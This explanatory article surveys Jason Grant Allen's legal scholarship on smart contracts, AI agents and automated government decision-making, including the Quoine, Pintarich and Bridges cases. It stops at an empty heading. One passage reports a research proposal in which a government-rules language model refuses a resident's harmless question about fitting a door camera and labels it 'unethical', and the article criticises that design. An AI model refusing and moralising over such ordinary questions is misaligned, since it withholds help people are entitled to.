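# Jason Grant Allen on artificial intelligence, law and public administration

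## Allen's career, his centres at SMU and the legal ideas behind his work

Jason Grant Allen is an associate professor of law at Singapore Management University (SMU) and the director of its Centre for Digital Law. He writes about what happens to old legal concepts, such as money, contract and public office, when people use software for work once done with paper documents and by human officials. Since 2023, much of his work has been about artificial intelligence (AI), including how governments use it. He approaches the subject as a lawyer rather than a computer scientist, asking who made a decision, under what power, and where the person affected can complain.

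### From Cambridge to Singapore

Allen studied law and German at the University of Tasmania and took a master's degree in international economic law at Augsburg. He began a doctorate in law at Cambridge in 2013 and finished it in 2017. The CV that SMU (2025) publishes also lists a year, 2016 to 2017, as judicial assistant to Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Chancellor of the High Court of England and Wales, the senior judge for its business and property cases. *Dr. Jason Grant Allen, LL.M*, a profile from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, where he later held a fellowship, gives the same dates.

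In 2017 he moved to Berlin on a fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. He worked at the Humboldt University's Centre for British Studies until 2022, apart from spells at other institutes in Berlin and London. Much of his writing in these years was about money and digital assets, which are things of value, such as bitcoin, that exist only as entries in a computer record. In 2018 he and Rosa Lastra wrote an expert report on virtual currencies for the European Parliament's economic committee. He published an article on property in digital coins in 2019, and in 2021 he published one with Will Bateman on how central banks create reserves. He also sat on a working group on digital assets at UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law.

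Bitcoin is a fair example of why this would interest a lawyer. A bitcoin is technically an entry in a shared ledger. If a thief gets control of it, a court has to decide whether the victim has lost property, which can't be settled by reading the code. The judge has to fit the bitcoin into an existing legal category or create a new one. Much of Allen's later work on AI deals with the same kind of problem.

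Allen published two books in 2022, one on public law and one on private law. *Non-Statutory Executive Powers and Judicial Review*, which he wrote alone, is about what a government may do without authority from a specific statute, such as making contracts or gathering information. *Smart Legal Contracts*, which he edited with Peter Hunn, is about binding contracts with some terms written in computer code.

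Allen joined SMU in August 2022, at first for half his working time. He spent the other half at Stirling & Rose Digital Law, an Australian technology law firm where he was a founding partner, according to SMU's *Curriculum Vitae*, an earlier version of his CV. The newer CV dates from February 2025, but his post has not changed since. His SMU staff page, *Jason Grant Allen*, lists him as associate professor and as director of the Centre for Digital Law from 2024 to the present. The centre's home page still named him as director at the start of December 2026.

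### A centre with a national purpose

The Centre for Digital Law grew out of a government grant. On 5 June 2018 SMU (2018) announced that its law school had won S$4.5 million to run a five-year research programme on the governance of AI and data use. The money came from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates Singapore's media and telecoms and promotes its digital industries. All of the country's institutes of higher learning could compete for the grant. It was the largest research grant the law school had received since its founding in 2007.

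The funders wanted new thinking on AI and data policy, research that would inform Singapore's own rules, and a reputation for the country as a "global thought leader" in the field. The Centre for AI and Data Governance opened on 24 September 2018 to do this work. In its launch announcement, SMU (2018) said the centre would also support the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which the government had announced that June to encourage companies to adopt AI responsibly. The centre's first director was Goh Yihan, the dean of the law school. In *Speech by Associate Professor Goh Yihan, Dean of SMU School of Law*, Goh (2018) said he wanted legal frameworks that would enable AI "as an economic driver" as well as ensure its beneficial use, and he hoped to make Singapore an "exporter of sound policy and good governance".

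This history affects how much weight to give Allen's later work on Singapore. IMDA, which helped to pay for the centre, also developed the Model AI Governance Framework, the voluntary guidance for companies that he assesses. That does not make his assessment wrong, and the five-year programme was nearly over when he took charge, but he writes as an informed insider rather than an outside auditor. The centre seems comfortable with that position. The SMU Centre for Digital Law's *About Us* states its ambition to be a "critical friend" to the people who build, buy and regulate new technology.

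The original programme had eight projects, on trust in AI, privacy, the labour force, automated vehicles, dispute resolution, financial technology, intellectual property and cross-border trade. None was mainly about the government's own use of AI to make decisions about people, the subject that Allen, with his background in public law, later brought to the centre.

Mark Findlay, who had been deputy director at the launch, succeeded Goh on 1 January 2020. Allen took over from Findlay on 1 January 2023, according to the dean's notice to the centre's partners (Lee, *Centre for AI and Data Governance Change of Directorship*). The staff page is consistent with that date, but Allen's CV gives 2022. Sources also differ on when the centre was founded. It opened in September 2018, but the SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance's *About* gives 2019, perhaps because the centre had not yet hired anyone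 when it opened.

In 2024 the law school merged the centre with the younger Centre for Computational Law and put Allen in charge of the new Centre for Digital Law. The SMU Yong Pung How School of Law's *Yearbook 2024-2025* lists three research clusters for the new centre: digital economy, digital society and digital government. The Centre for Computational Law had been more technical. Its main project, put at S$15 million in its *Bridging computer science and law*, was L4, a programming language for writing laws and contracts in a form that computers can process. So the merged centre uses "digital law" to mean both the law that applies to digital technology and the conversion of law itself into digital form.

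Allen sets out the general idea behind this work in his director's welcome message on the centre's home page. He writes that new technologies let people do more things and so create more situations in which people have to coordinate. He calls law the "paradigm mode of social coordination" and says it also shapes the alternatives, such as markets and informal norms. A welcome message is not the place to defend such a broad claim, and an economist or a sociologist might rank the three differently. But the claim explains why he looks first for the legal rule underneath a technical system.

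### The research grants

Allen holds two AI grants as joint principal investigator. The smaller is S$250,000 from Singapore's Ministry of Education for a project on "responsible AI" in public administration, which he shares with David Lo, a professor of software engineering at SMU. The project began on 1 December 2023 and was due to run for 24 months. The SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Operationalising “Responsible Artificial Intelligence” (RAI) in Public Administration* says that many bodies have published ethical principles for AI but few have explained how to comply with them, and that the principles connect poorly with both legal remedies and technical standards. The team planned to write scenarios showing how hard it is to turn a legal requirement into something a program can check, and to build prototypes that would solve part of the problem. It also intended the project to lay the groundwork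 for a larger funding bid.

The other grant is S$500,000 over 36 months from AI Singapore, a national research programme, for language models suited to Singapore's governance problems. AI Singapore's *AI Governance Research Grant Call* page for 2023 lists a ceiling of S$800,000 for projects with several investigators. Allen's partners are Soujanya Poria, Roy Lee and Ilya Farber, and the work spans SMU, the Singapore University of Technology and Design and a computing institute of the state research agency A*STAR. The CV lists a start date of March 2024, while the *Funded Projects* page of DeCLaRe Lab, Poria's research group, lists January 2024 to December 2026.

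A general-purpose language model may never have seen the rules of a particular Singapore agency. If someone asks it what happens to the solar panels on a housing block when the block is redeveloped, it might give a fluent answer with no basis. The SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Toward Developing Trustworthy and Responsible Large Language Models* describes a remedy. The researchers train the model on law and policy documents. When a question comes in, they also retrieve the relevant passages and give them to the model with the question. They then check the draft answer against outside sources and attach the supporting text.

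They also want the model to refuse some questions. Their example is a resident who asks how to fit a security camera at the front door of a public-housing flat, which they say the rules prohibit. The proposed model would decline and cite the rule. Oddly, the proposal lists this under "unethical queries", though the resident has done nothing unethical by asking. A plain statement of the rule and of any way to get permission would help the resident most. The example treats a breach of an agency's rules as a moral wrong, though a lawyer would normally distinguish the two.

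The SMU Urban Institute's *Major Research Grant Awarded* (2026) announces a grant, not listed in Allen's 2025 CV, for a four-year study of AI governance in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok, Jakarta, Ho Chi Minh City and Manila. The geographer Orlando Woods leads the study, and Allen is one of six co-investigators. Loh reported for SMU that the team plans to collect up to 3,000 survey responses in each city, conduct about 1,320 interviews overall, and follow two or three public AI systems per city from policy idea through purchase to daily use. If the study succeeds, it will provide evidence of how residents experience these systems, which legal analysis of official documents cannot provide.

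### A benefit claim refused by software

Four legal terms recur in Allen's work, and one invented case can explain them. Suppose a man loses his job and applies to a government agency for a benefit in a month when he earns nothing. A statute grants the benefit to anyone whose income in the month of the claim is below a fixed limit. The agency's software takes his earnings for the whole year from tax records, divides them by twelve, gets a figure above the limit and sends him a letter of refusal.

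This is **automated decision-making**, the use of software to make or largely determine a decision that affects a person's rights or interests. The words "largely determine" cover cases where a person takes the final step but the software settles the outcome, such as when an official clicks "approve" on each refusal without opening the file.

The **rule of law** is the principle that those in power must act under public, general and predictable rules, and that people can challenge them before independent courts. Software may serve part of this principle rather well, since it applies the same limit to every claimant. But in the example, the man could read the statute and still not know about the division by twelve, because the agency never published it. If the letter does not mention the method either, he has little basis for challenging the decision in court.

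If he finds out anyway, he can ask for **judicial review**, in which a court examines whether a public body acted within its legal powers and by a fair procedure. The judge would consider whether the agency applied the test in the statute, which was about one month's income, and whether it gave him a chance to correct the figure, but not whether he deserves the money. On these facts he has a good case on both points. If he wins, the court will usually cancel the refusal and require the agency to decide again lawfully, rather than award the benefit itself.

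The **general law** is existing law that applies to AI but was not written specifically for it. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, stress its importance for Singapore, which has no general AI statute. They write that victims can sue under the general law when the use of AI leads to injury, property damage or financial loss. They name the Sale of Goods Act, the common law of contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), and the Personal Data Protection Act.

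They are right that there is already law here, but the benefit claimant's case shows how uneven its protection can be. He has no contract with the company that supplied the software. To win in negligence, he would have to persuade a court that the agency or the supplier owed him a duty of care, which is difficult when the only harm is lost money. The Personal Data Protection Act would not help him against the agency, because it exempts public agencies from its data protection duties. Judicial review is probably his most useful remedy, which is one reason Allen's background in public law matters to his work on AI.

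### Three questions, and where Allen answers them

Allen takes a position on three questions:

- How can software create legal effects, such as a binding contract or a valid official decision?
- What does lawful use of AI by government require?
- Is Singapore's voluntary approach to AI governance enough?

Allen's answers are scattered across sources that deserve different amounts of trust. His articles and books are the best evidence, because in them he had room to argue and was responsible for the wording, but several are joint work. *Governing intelligence*, the main article on Singapore, has three authors, and a reader cannot tell whose view a given sentence expresses.

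Allen has written most of his work on software and legal effects alone. One of these solo pieces started as a draft for a 2021 seminar of COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law. According to COHUBICOL's *Philosophers Seminar 2021*, participants read full drafts in advance, while the public got only abstracts.

The record on government use of AI includes much second-hand material. The SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance's *Operationalising 'Responsible AI' in Public Administration* (2023) summarises a conference talk by Allen in five takeaways of about a sentence each, in the centre's words. A short notice from SMU (2023) describes a newspaper commentary on ChatGPT in the public service that he wrote with his colleague Ong Li Min. They called for safeguards and for people to check the chatbot's output. He has also spoken to reporters, for instance in a July 2023 briefing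 on AI and trade for the National Press Foundation, an American body that trains journalists. Such remarks show what he chose to stress to a lay audience but are less useful for fine distinctions. The grant descriptions are even weaker evidence of Allen's own views, since they set out what a whole team hoped to achieve before doing the work.

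## How software can create legal effects

Allen came to this question through contracts. In 2018 he published an article on "smart contracts", the usual name for code that carries out a deal automatically, for example by releasing a payment when goods arrive. A later version opens Allen and Hunn's *Smart Legal Contracts* (2022). The book's title adds the word "legal" because a lot of such code involves no binding contract.

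### Code inside a contract

In *Wrapped and Stacked*, Allen (2022) gives at least as much weight to formalisation as to automation, which writers on smart contracts tend to emphasise. Formalisation means rewriting a promise in a language strict enough for a machine to run. A bank standing order already automates payment and raises few problems for contract law. Formalisation raises more, because the parties have to settle in advance what they would otherwise leave to good sense.

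Allen expects that most smart contracts will be "wrapped" in a conventional written contract and operate within a national legal system. He calls the result a **contract stack**, after the stacked layers of software in a computer. Its layers include what the parties said in ordinary language, what they wrote in code, and the legal rules that apply whether or not the parties mentioned them.

Suppose a bakery orders flour under a written contract that allows for "reasonable delay". The parties also write a script that pays the mill if a scanner records the delivery by noon on Friday and cancels the order if it doesn't. A flood closes the road, and the flour arrives at two o'clock that day. The script has cancelled the order, but the delay was probably reasonable under the written terms, so the bakery may still owe the price. Allen thinks contract law will have to develop around conflicts like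 this one, and he is surely right that they matter more than whether code "is" a contract. But the stack only describes the problem. It contains no rule of priority, so a judge still has to decide which layer prevails if the parties haven't agreed on one.

In *Smart Legal Contracts* (2023), a set of slides for Tasmanian lawyers, Allen writes that smart contracts are "neither smart, nor contracts" and that lawyers should think of a "smart clause" as one more element of an agreement. He prefers the term "transactional scripts", which also appears in the title of Cohney and Hoffman's American law review article, *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks*. Stephen Estcourt, the judge who spoke after him that day, was more enthusiastic. In the Supreme Court of Tasmania's *Law Society CPD Presentation on Smart Contracts* (2023), Estcourt said that smart contracts could do away with paper contracts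 and complicated enforcement. If Allen is right that the code sits inside a wider agreement, most of the paper contract will remain.

Allen also explains in the slides why formalisation is hard. Linguists distinguish a sentence's grammar and the meaning of its words from pragmatics, which is what a listener takes the sentence to mean in context. A threat to kill someone means something different in a game than in a fight. Allen points out that contract lawyers have always done pragmatics, and he quotes Lord Hoffmann's speech in a 1997 English case, *Investors' Compensation Scheme v West Bromwich Building Society*. Hoffmann held that a document means what a reasonable person who knew the background would take the parties to have meant, and that the background may even show that they used the wrong words.

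Allen added that computers are bad at pragmatics and that this would be hard to fix. This claim quickly became outdated for computers in general, since language models now routinely handle examples like his. It remains true of the bakery's script, which runs as written whatever the weather. The parties could ask a language model to judge whether the delay was reasonable, but they would give up much of the certainty that made them want code.

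### Magic words and documentary acts

Contracts are one example of how people use words to change legal positions. A registrar does this by pronouncing two people married, which philosophers call a speech act. People can also transfer land by signing a deed. Allen calls an act done by means of a document a **documentary act**, and he asks what happens when the document is a running program.

SMU lists two talks by Allen on this idea, "Abracadabra!" in Berlin in October 2019 and one at the COHUBICOL seminar in November 2021, where the paper was titled "Doing Things With Algorithms". In February 2025 the university still listed the resulting article, now called "Abracadabra: Law, Language and Agency in the Digital Society", as forthcoming. Readers have to judge the argument from the seminar paper's one-paragraph abstract, which describes the problems but offers no solutions.

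The abstract that COHUBICOL published starts from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology will look like magic. Allen knows that computers aren't magical, but he borrows from the anthropology of magic the idea that a person can change the world by saying the right words in the right way. He applies this idea to code in private law and in public law, where it bears on automated decisions by public bodies. He says only that "dynamic" documents "appear, at least," to perform acts.

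The comparison with magic works for form, because a wrong word makes a spell or a program fail, as it did many old legal formulas. It is weaker at explaining why the words work. A believer thinks the spell acts by itself, whereas a deed transfers land only because courts and registries treat it as doing so. Code mixes the two awkwardly, because it does move money by itself, but whether the recipient may keep the money depends on the law.

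Allen concludes that lawyers need a better understanding of documents and documentary acts, and a better model of the "deontic and capacitative logic" behind automated acts. Deontic logic deals with duties and permissions, while the capacitative part deals with legal powers, meaning what a person can change in law. For example, a shop owner might tell an assistant never to give a discount above 10%. If she gives a customer 20%, she has broken her duty, but the customer can probably keep the discount because the owner let her appear to have the power to set the price. Software often doesn't separate duties from powers, because a well-built system blocks whatever it forbids. A model of legal acts would have to record separately what the program may do and what it can validly do.

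None of this requires a general theory of documents. *Beyond Human* (2022), a chapter by another contributor to Allen's book, discusses one such theory, the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris's view that the social world is fundamentally a world of documents, if memories count as inscriptions in the mind. A lawyer can accept that a deed transfers land without accepting that other social relations, such as friendship, are also documents.

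The lawyer Gabriele Buchholtz raised a more practical objection in another of the abstracts that COHUBICOL published. Buchholtz thinks that people can formalise the law only in simple cases, and that it is hard to tell in advance which cases are simple. A sale of one currency for another at a stated price looks about as simple as a contract can be.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

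Allen's slides mention the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) once, as an example of automated contract formation on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that records bitcoin. The slides don't analyse the case, but it is a good test of his ideas. It had little to do with a blockchain, because Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, used its own software to match orders and record balances in its own database.

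Quoine itself also placed most of the standing offers on the exchange, through a program that took its prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English trading firm, used a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. It set prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen knew that it would stall if there were too few orders, so he programmed it to offer one ether, a rival currency to bitcoin, for 10 bitcoin in that case. The market rate was then about 0.04 bitcoin.

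On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program, which lost contact with the other exchanges and stopped placing orders. The program gave no warning because an alert had been disabled. Over the next six days the remaining orders dwindled. On the night of 19 April the exchange's software calculated, from the few prices left, that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It began buying ether for them at the best price available, which was soon Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, although one of the two customers owned only 13.5 bitcoin. At the market rate B2C2 would have received about 12 bitcoin.

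At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, although under its own terms a filled order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine had the technical power to change the balances, and the dispute was over whether it also had the legal power. Allen's second conclusion is about this difference between technical and legal power.

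The court readily found that contracts existed. Both sides had chosen to deal through programs and were bound by the trades the programs made, even though nobody on either side knew that a trade would happen or at what price. The judges compared the situation to an older English case about a ticket machine, where the owner makes an offer by leaving the machine ready to take money.

Quoine's main defence was **unilateral mistake**, which can release a party who was wrong about the deal when the other side knew it. The doctrine has two versions in Singapore:

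- At common law, the mistake must be about a term of the contract and the other party must actually have known of it. The contract is then void.
- In equity, a body of rules that judges developed to soften the common law, it is enough that the other party ought to have known, but that party must also have acted unconscionably. A court can then set the contract aside.

The court had to decide what B2C2 knew at midnight, when everyone was asleep. Four of the five judges looked to what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the code until the trade, because both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running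 and protect his firm, and the majority agreed. Because his knowledge after writing the code also counted, the result might have been different if he had learned of the fault on 18 April and left the program running to exploit it. Goh Yihan, the SMU centre's first director, had advised the court as a neutral expert and recommended focusing on the programmer.

The majority also held that the borrowers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim, though it defeated a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin on trust.

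Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He agreed that the common law version of mistake did not fit, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. His test was what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered Boonen's email evidence of that. The majority thought the email came too late to count and even suggested innocence, since a man who had planned the windfall would be unlikely to report a breakdown. Mance objected that the majority's test could be met only if Boonen had foreseen this particular accident, or if every conceivable trade at his price would have been an error.

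Mance is more persuasive about this price, which no informed trader would have paid. The majority's rule is more practical in a market, because people resell what they buy. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance would have protected innocent later buyers, but a court using his test would still have to distinguish an absurd price from a very good one, and most disputes will be less obvious than this one.

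The judges disagreed about how far the law of mistake, in one layer of Allen's stack, could correct what the code had done in another, and the stack does not show which of them was right.

### Agents and instruments

In law, an **agent** is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind them. Programmers now also use the word for AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Allen has worked on the overlap between these meanings since at least October 2019, when he gave a paper in Philadelphia called "'Smart Contracts' as Agentive Algorithms". In 2020 he advised UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, on AI and automation in contracting. His chapter "Agency and Liability" appeared in 2022 in a handbook on AI law edited by Charles Kerrigan, and SMU lists a version with Florian Gamper for the second edition. The titles show that he sees a question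 of agency here, but not whether he would call the software itself an agent.

One camp, represented by *Agency Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, considers the whole problem overstated. On this view, an AI system is an instrument of the person or company that uses it, and liability belongs with the people who develop and operate it. The approach is attractive because a firm can't blame its software as it might blame a rogue employee, and nobody has to decide whether a program can owe a duty.

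Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds more use for agency law. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it must report back, and whether it can hand work to other agents. Agency law has dealt with such questions for centuries, under headings such as authority and loyalty. But Kolt thinks its usual remedies of monitoring and penalties, which suit human agents, may do little about software that works very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to assign liability.

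The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one can ask agency law's questions about authority without treating a program as a legal person. The harder issue is whether existing rules of attribution, which decide whose acts and knowledge count as a party's own, are enough when nobody foresaw what the software would do.

Treating software as its user's instrument probably works for acts. If a company sends an AI agent to buy laptops and it orders 400, the company has bought 400 laptops, just as B2C2 had sold its ether. Knowledge is harder to deal with this way. Suppose the seller had listed the laptops at $15 instead of $1,500, and the AI system recorded in its working that the price was obviously an error before placing the order. If a human employee had done this, a court could normally treat the employee's knowledge as the company's, and the seller would escape the contract.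 But an instrument has no knowledge to attribute to the company, and if the company's staff were asleep and the system's developer had never heard of the seller, no person knew of the error either. On a strict instrument view, the seller is therefore worse off because the buyer used software.

*Quoine* doesn't resolve this, because the majority confined its rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own". A later court could adapt the existing rules in two ways. It could ask what the company should have known when it deployed the system, since the majority referred at one point to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's. Or it could adopt Mance's test, which would protect the laptop seller without giving the AI system any legal status. Mance's test looks better suited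 to AI agents because it doesn't depend on finding a human who foresaw the mistake.

### Advice to lawyers and judges

Allen has presented these ideas to practitioners as well as academics. The Law Society of Tasmania (2023) advertised his April 2023 seminar as a source of practical points from the book. In his slides, Allen wrote that the law has yet to have its "Excel moment". Lawyers still check by hand whether clauses conflict, much as accountants before the spreadsheet had to recalculate the other figures whenever they changed one. He hoped for a drafting tool that would do for contracts what the spreadsheet did for accounts, and for contracts that could draw on outside data and show a business its current position.

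He saw generative AI as a possible "co-pilot" for writing such contracts, and expected the tools to improve with better training data, such as a large law firm's documents. But he warned that they produce false information, repeat errors in their training data and make it tempting to stop thinking. A lawyer in Hobart, for example, might get a draft based on American law. These warnings matter more for smart clauses than for ordinary drafting, because faulty code may make a payment before a lawyer can correct it.

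According to SMU, Allen taught a class on "critical legal coding" with Natalia Crnomarkovic and Megan Ma in May 2022. The class was part of a series on "rules as code", the kind of drafting the L4 language was designed for. Ma had also been at the COHUBICOL seminar, with a paper on how computational models of law neglect pragmatics. Allen described the same weakness to the Tasmanian lawyers a year later.

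He has also spoken twice to the Singapore Judicial College, which trains the country's judges. His January 2022 talk was about how courts treat cryptoassets, and his April 2024 talk covered current issues in technology law and regulation. Neither title refers to judges using AI to decide cases.

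## What lawful use of AI by government requires

Allen gave his broadest account of what lawful use requires on 22 September 2023 at TechLaw.Fest, a legal technology conference in Singapore. He divided responsible AI in public administration into three layers. The technical layer covers data quality and model design, and the organisational layer covers how an agency deploys the system and what it leaves to people. The external liability layer is the law that applies when something goes wrong. He also said governments should build tools that augment human decision-makers instead of replacing them, because doing so can prevent ethical problems later.

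All of this comes from the summary by the SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance, not a transcript, and Allen may have qualified his advice about augmentation. The summary doesn't indicate what he would advise when a program makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

### One refusal, three layers

In the invented benefit case, the agency's software averaged a man's earnings over the year, although the statute counted only his earnings in the month of his claim. Checks at the technical layer would catch another person's tax record or a misplaced decimal point. They would probably miss the averaging, because the data are accurate and the division is correct. Finding the error requires a test based on the statute. For example, if the limit is $1,000 a month, a claimant who earned $24,000 by June and nothing since should get the benefit in July, but the software denies it. Writing that test requires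 a lawyer who knows how the software works or an engineer who has read the statute.

At the organisational layer, a caseworker could catch the error if her screen showed how the software reached its figure and she had the authority to overrule it. If the screen shows only "income above limit", she has no reason to look further. The agency could also check a sample of refusals each month against payslips, which would expose the pattern even if no caseworker noticed it.

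A judge, at the external layer, would see the problem quickly, but by then the man would have gone months without the money. Other people who got the same letter and didn't sue may gain nothing from his win unless the agency reopens their cases.

Australia made a very similar mistake in its Robodebt programme, which recovered supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Philip Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, described the programme in his SMU lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025). It wrongly assumed that a claimant's income was spread evenly across reporting periods. The government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people. Better engineering alone would not have helped, because the software did what officials wanted. Allen's layers help locate a failure like this one, but they contain no test of lawfulness, which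 has to come from public law.

Canada's federal government has tried to set out the organisational layer in written rules. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-making, an agency answers 48 questions about risk and 33 about precautions, and the score puts the system on one of four levels. At the higher levels, a person must make the final decision, and anyone refused a benefit must get a meaningful explanation. The administrative lawyer Paul Daly is unconvinced, pointing out in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that the directive carries no sanctions. He adds that a scheme like Robodebt might not have counted as high-impact, because its consequences were reversible.

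### The journal issue with David Lo

Allen took up the same problem with David Lo, his partner on the public administration grant, in a themed issue of a Cambridge University Press journal. In their call for papers, *Responsible AI in Public Administration* (2024), they ask what responsible AI requires of public bodies and how to put those requirements into practice. The second question matters because the thing to regulate is a "socio-technical system", as the SMU Centre for Digital Law says of the grant project. On this view, an agency can't make a model responsible by adjusting the model alone. Restricting what a model can do may also make it less useful.

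The editors object to a "two-track model" in which lawyers and ethicists work on one side and technologists and businesspeople on the other. They want governance built into a system's development and operation from the start. The averaging error supports their view, since a lawyer who saw only the agency's policy and an engineer who saw only the specification could both have approved their half. But the call doesn't cover the risk that a lawyer who helped design a system may be a poor judge of whether it is lawful. An agency would therefore also need a reviewer who had no part in building it.

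Full papers were due by 30 September 2025, and it is unclear whether any have been published. The CV that SMU published in February 2025 lists Allen as joint editor of the issue but no article of his own for it.

### Powers without a statute

The benefit claimant can at least check the software against a statute, but governments also do a great deal with information under no particular statute. Allen's examples in *Non-Statutory Executive Powers and Judicial Review* include collecting and disseminating information and "even keeping lists". He writes that such acts are mostly mundane but can matter enormously to a person who finds their name on a list of suspected terrorists.

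Government powers that don't come from a statute are awkward for judicial review because the judge must first find the limits of the power and has no statutory words to start from. A government lawyer can argue that the Crown, the legal person that stands for the state in British law, is like anyone else and may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. On that argument, a ministry could keep a list of people it distrusts because anyone may keep a list of neighbours they distrust.

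Allen's reply rests on the concept of **office**, an impersonal role that exists separately from whoever holds it. In a 2019 post, *New Directions in Administrative Law Theory*, he asks why an act by "Bob or Sally" is official at all. He answers that it counts as the state's act only because legal rules make it so, and the rules that give the office its powers also limit them. His book distinguishes two kinds of rule:

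- Rules of competence set what an office can do. An act beyond them has no legal effect.
- Rules of conduct govern how and for what purposes an official may use a power. An act that breaks them is valid until a court sets it aside.

Both kinds apply whether or not there is a statute. In *A Unified Category of ‘Non-Statutory Executive Powers’* (2022), Allen therefore puts all non-statutory powers, from grand ones such as making treaties to mundane ones, in one category for judicial review.

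Allen's post responds to Adam Perry, who argues that the mundane powers are not legal powers in the first place. Allen's position seems better for the person on the list, because it gives a court a reason to ask what the list is for. It is less useful to an official who wants to know in advance whether a new database is allowed. Allen thinks judges can determine unwritten limits as well as written ones, but the official has no judgment to consult until somebody sues.

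Suppose a city agency combines electricity readings with housing records to list flats that owners may be subletting illegally. No statute mentions the list, and the residents never hear of it. In July 2023, Allen gave a talk in Wellington called "The Third Source, The Fourth Branch, and Data Governance in the Smart City". "Third source" is his term for the mundane powers, so the title shows that he connected them with data governance in smart cities. SMU's CV gives only the title, not his conclusions. He has since written about data in smart cities with two colleagues, in "Beyond Consent". His book is about human officials, and applying it to software goes beyond what he says there.

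The nearest court case is *Bridges*, which Sales discussed at SMU. In April 2017 South Wales Police began a trial of cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist. The force justified the trial by citing data protection law, a national code for surveillance cameras and its own policies. The English Court of Appeal found "fundamental deficiencies" in this framework, because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It also held that the police had failed to check whether the software was racially biased. The claimant won on the human right to private life and on a statutory duty to consider equality. Singapore has no direct counterpart to either, so a claimant there would depend much more on the kind of common law limits Allen describes.

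### Does a decision need a mind?

Allen's advice to augment officials leaves room for a lot of software. Will Bateman, who wrote with Allen on central banks, is stricter. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* (2019), he argues that public law assumes a decision-maker who can interpret difficult legal texts, respond to changing circumstances and give clear reasons. By default, the law also holds responsible a human being who bears political and social responsibility for the result. Until automated systems meet these standards, Bateman thinks lawyers should be sceptical of claims that agencies can automate statutory powers.

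There is a good case for this, because when Parliament gives an official a power, it expects somebody to read the claim, notice what is unusual about it and answer for the outcome. Nobody did that for the benefit claimant. Language models have weakened Bateman's first assumption since 2019, because they can now read a statute and apply it to unusual facts with some skill. They have not weakened his last assumption, because a minister can't dismiss a model for misconduct in office and a parliamentary committee can't summon it.

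*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax case in the Federal Court of Australia, shows both the appeal of Bateman's position and what can go wrong with it. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, spoke to both men and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer system generated and sent a letter. In the letter, dated 8 December 2014, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January, a sum it described as "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on the last day.

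The tax office later said that it had never decided whether to waive the interest, and in May 2016 it waived only a very small part. Celantano testified that he had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. He had also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

Two of the three appeal judges found for the tax office. They accepted that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle the whole debt. But in their view a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so nobody had decided to waive it. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

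Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it was the same as if Celantano had dictated a letter, received a faulty version from the typist and signed it unread. Kerr would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. He noted that Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and that some statutes expressly allowed a computer program to decide. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this.

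Kerr has the better argument. The letter was what Allen calls a documentary act, and Pintarich and his bank had no way to know what an official had been thinking. The majority's rule might help the benefit claimant, who could say that no one had decided his claim and ask a court to order the agency to consider it properly. In *Pintarich* it helped the agency, which was not bound by its own letter because its official had not read it. Bateman's argument doesn't require that outcome, because an agency can need a responsible human before it automates a power and still be bound by what its system sends out if it goes ahead without one.

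Parliament could settle the point by statute, but Daly warns that this would have a limited effect. A statute that allows a program to decide mostly removes the *Pintarich* objection, but the agency must still act fairly, for proper purposes and within its powers. For cases without such a statute, AUSPUBLAW, an Australian public law blog, still lists the need for human cognition among the novel questions that automated decisions raise.

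### Judges as a stopgap

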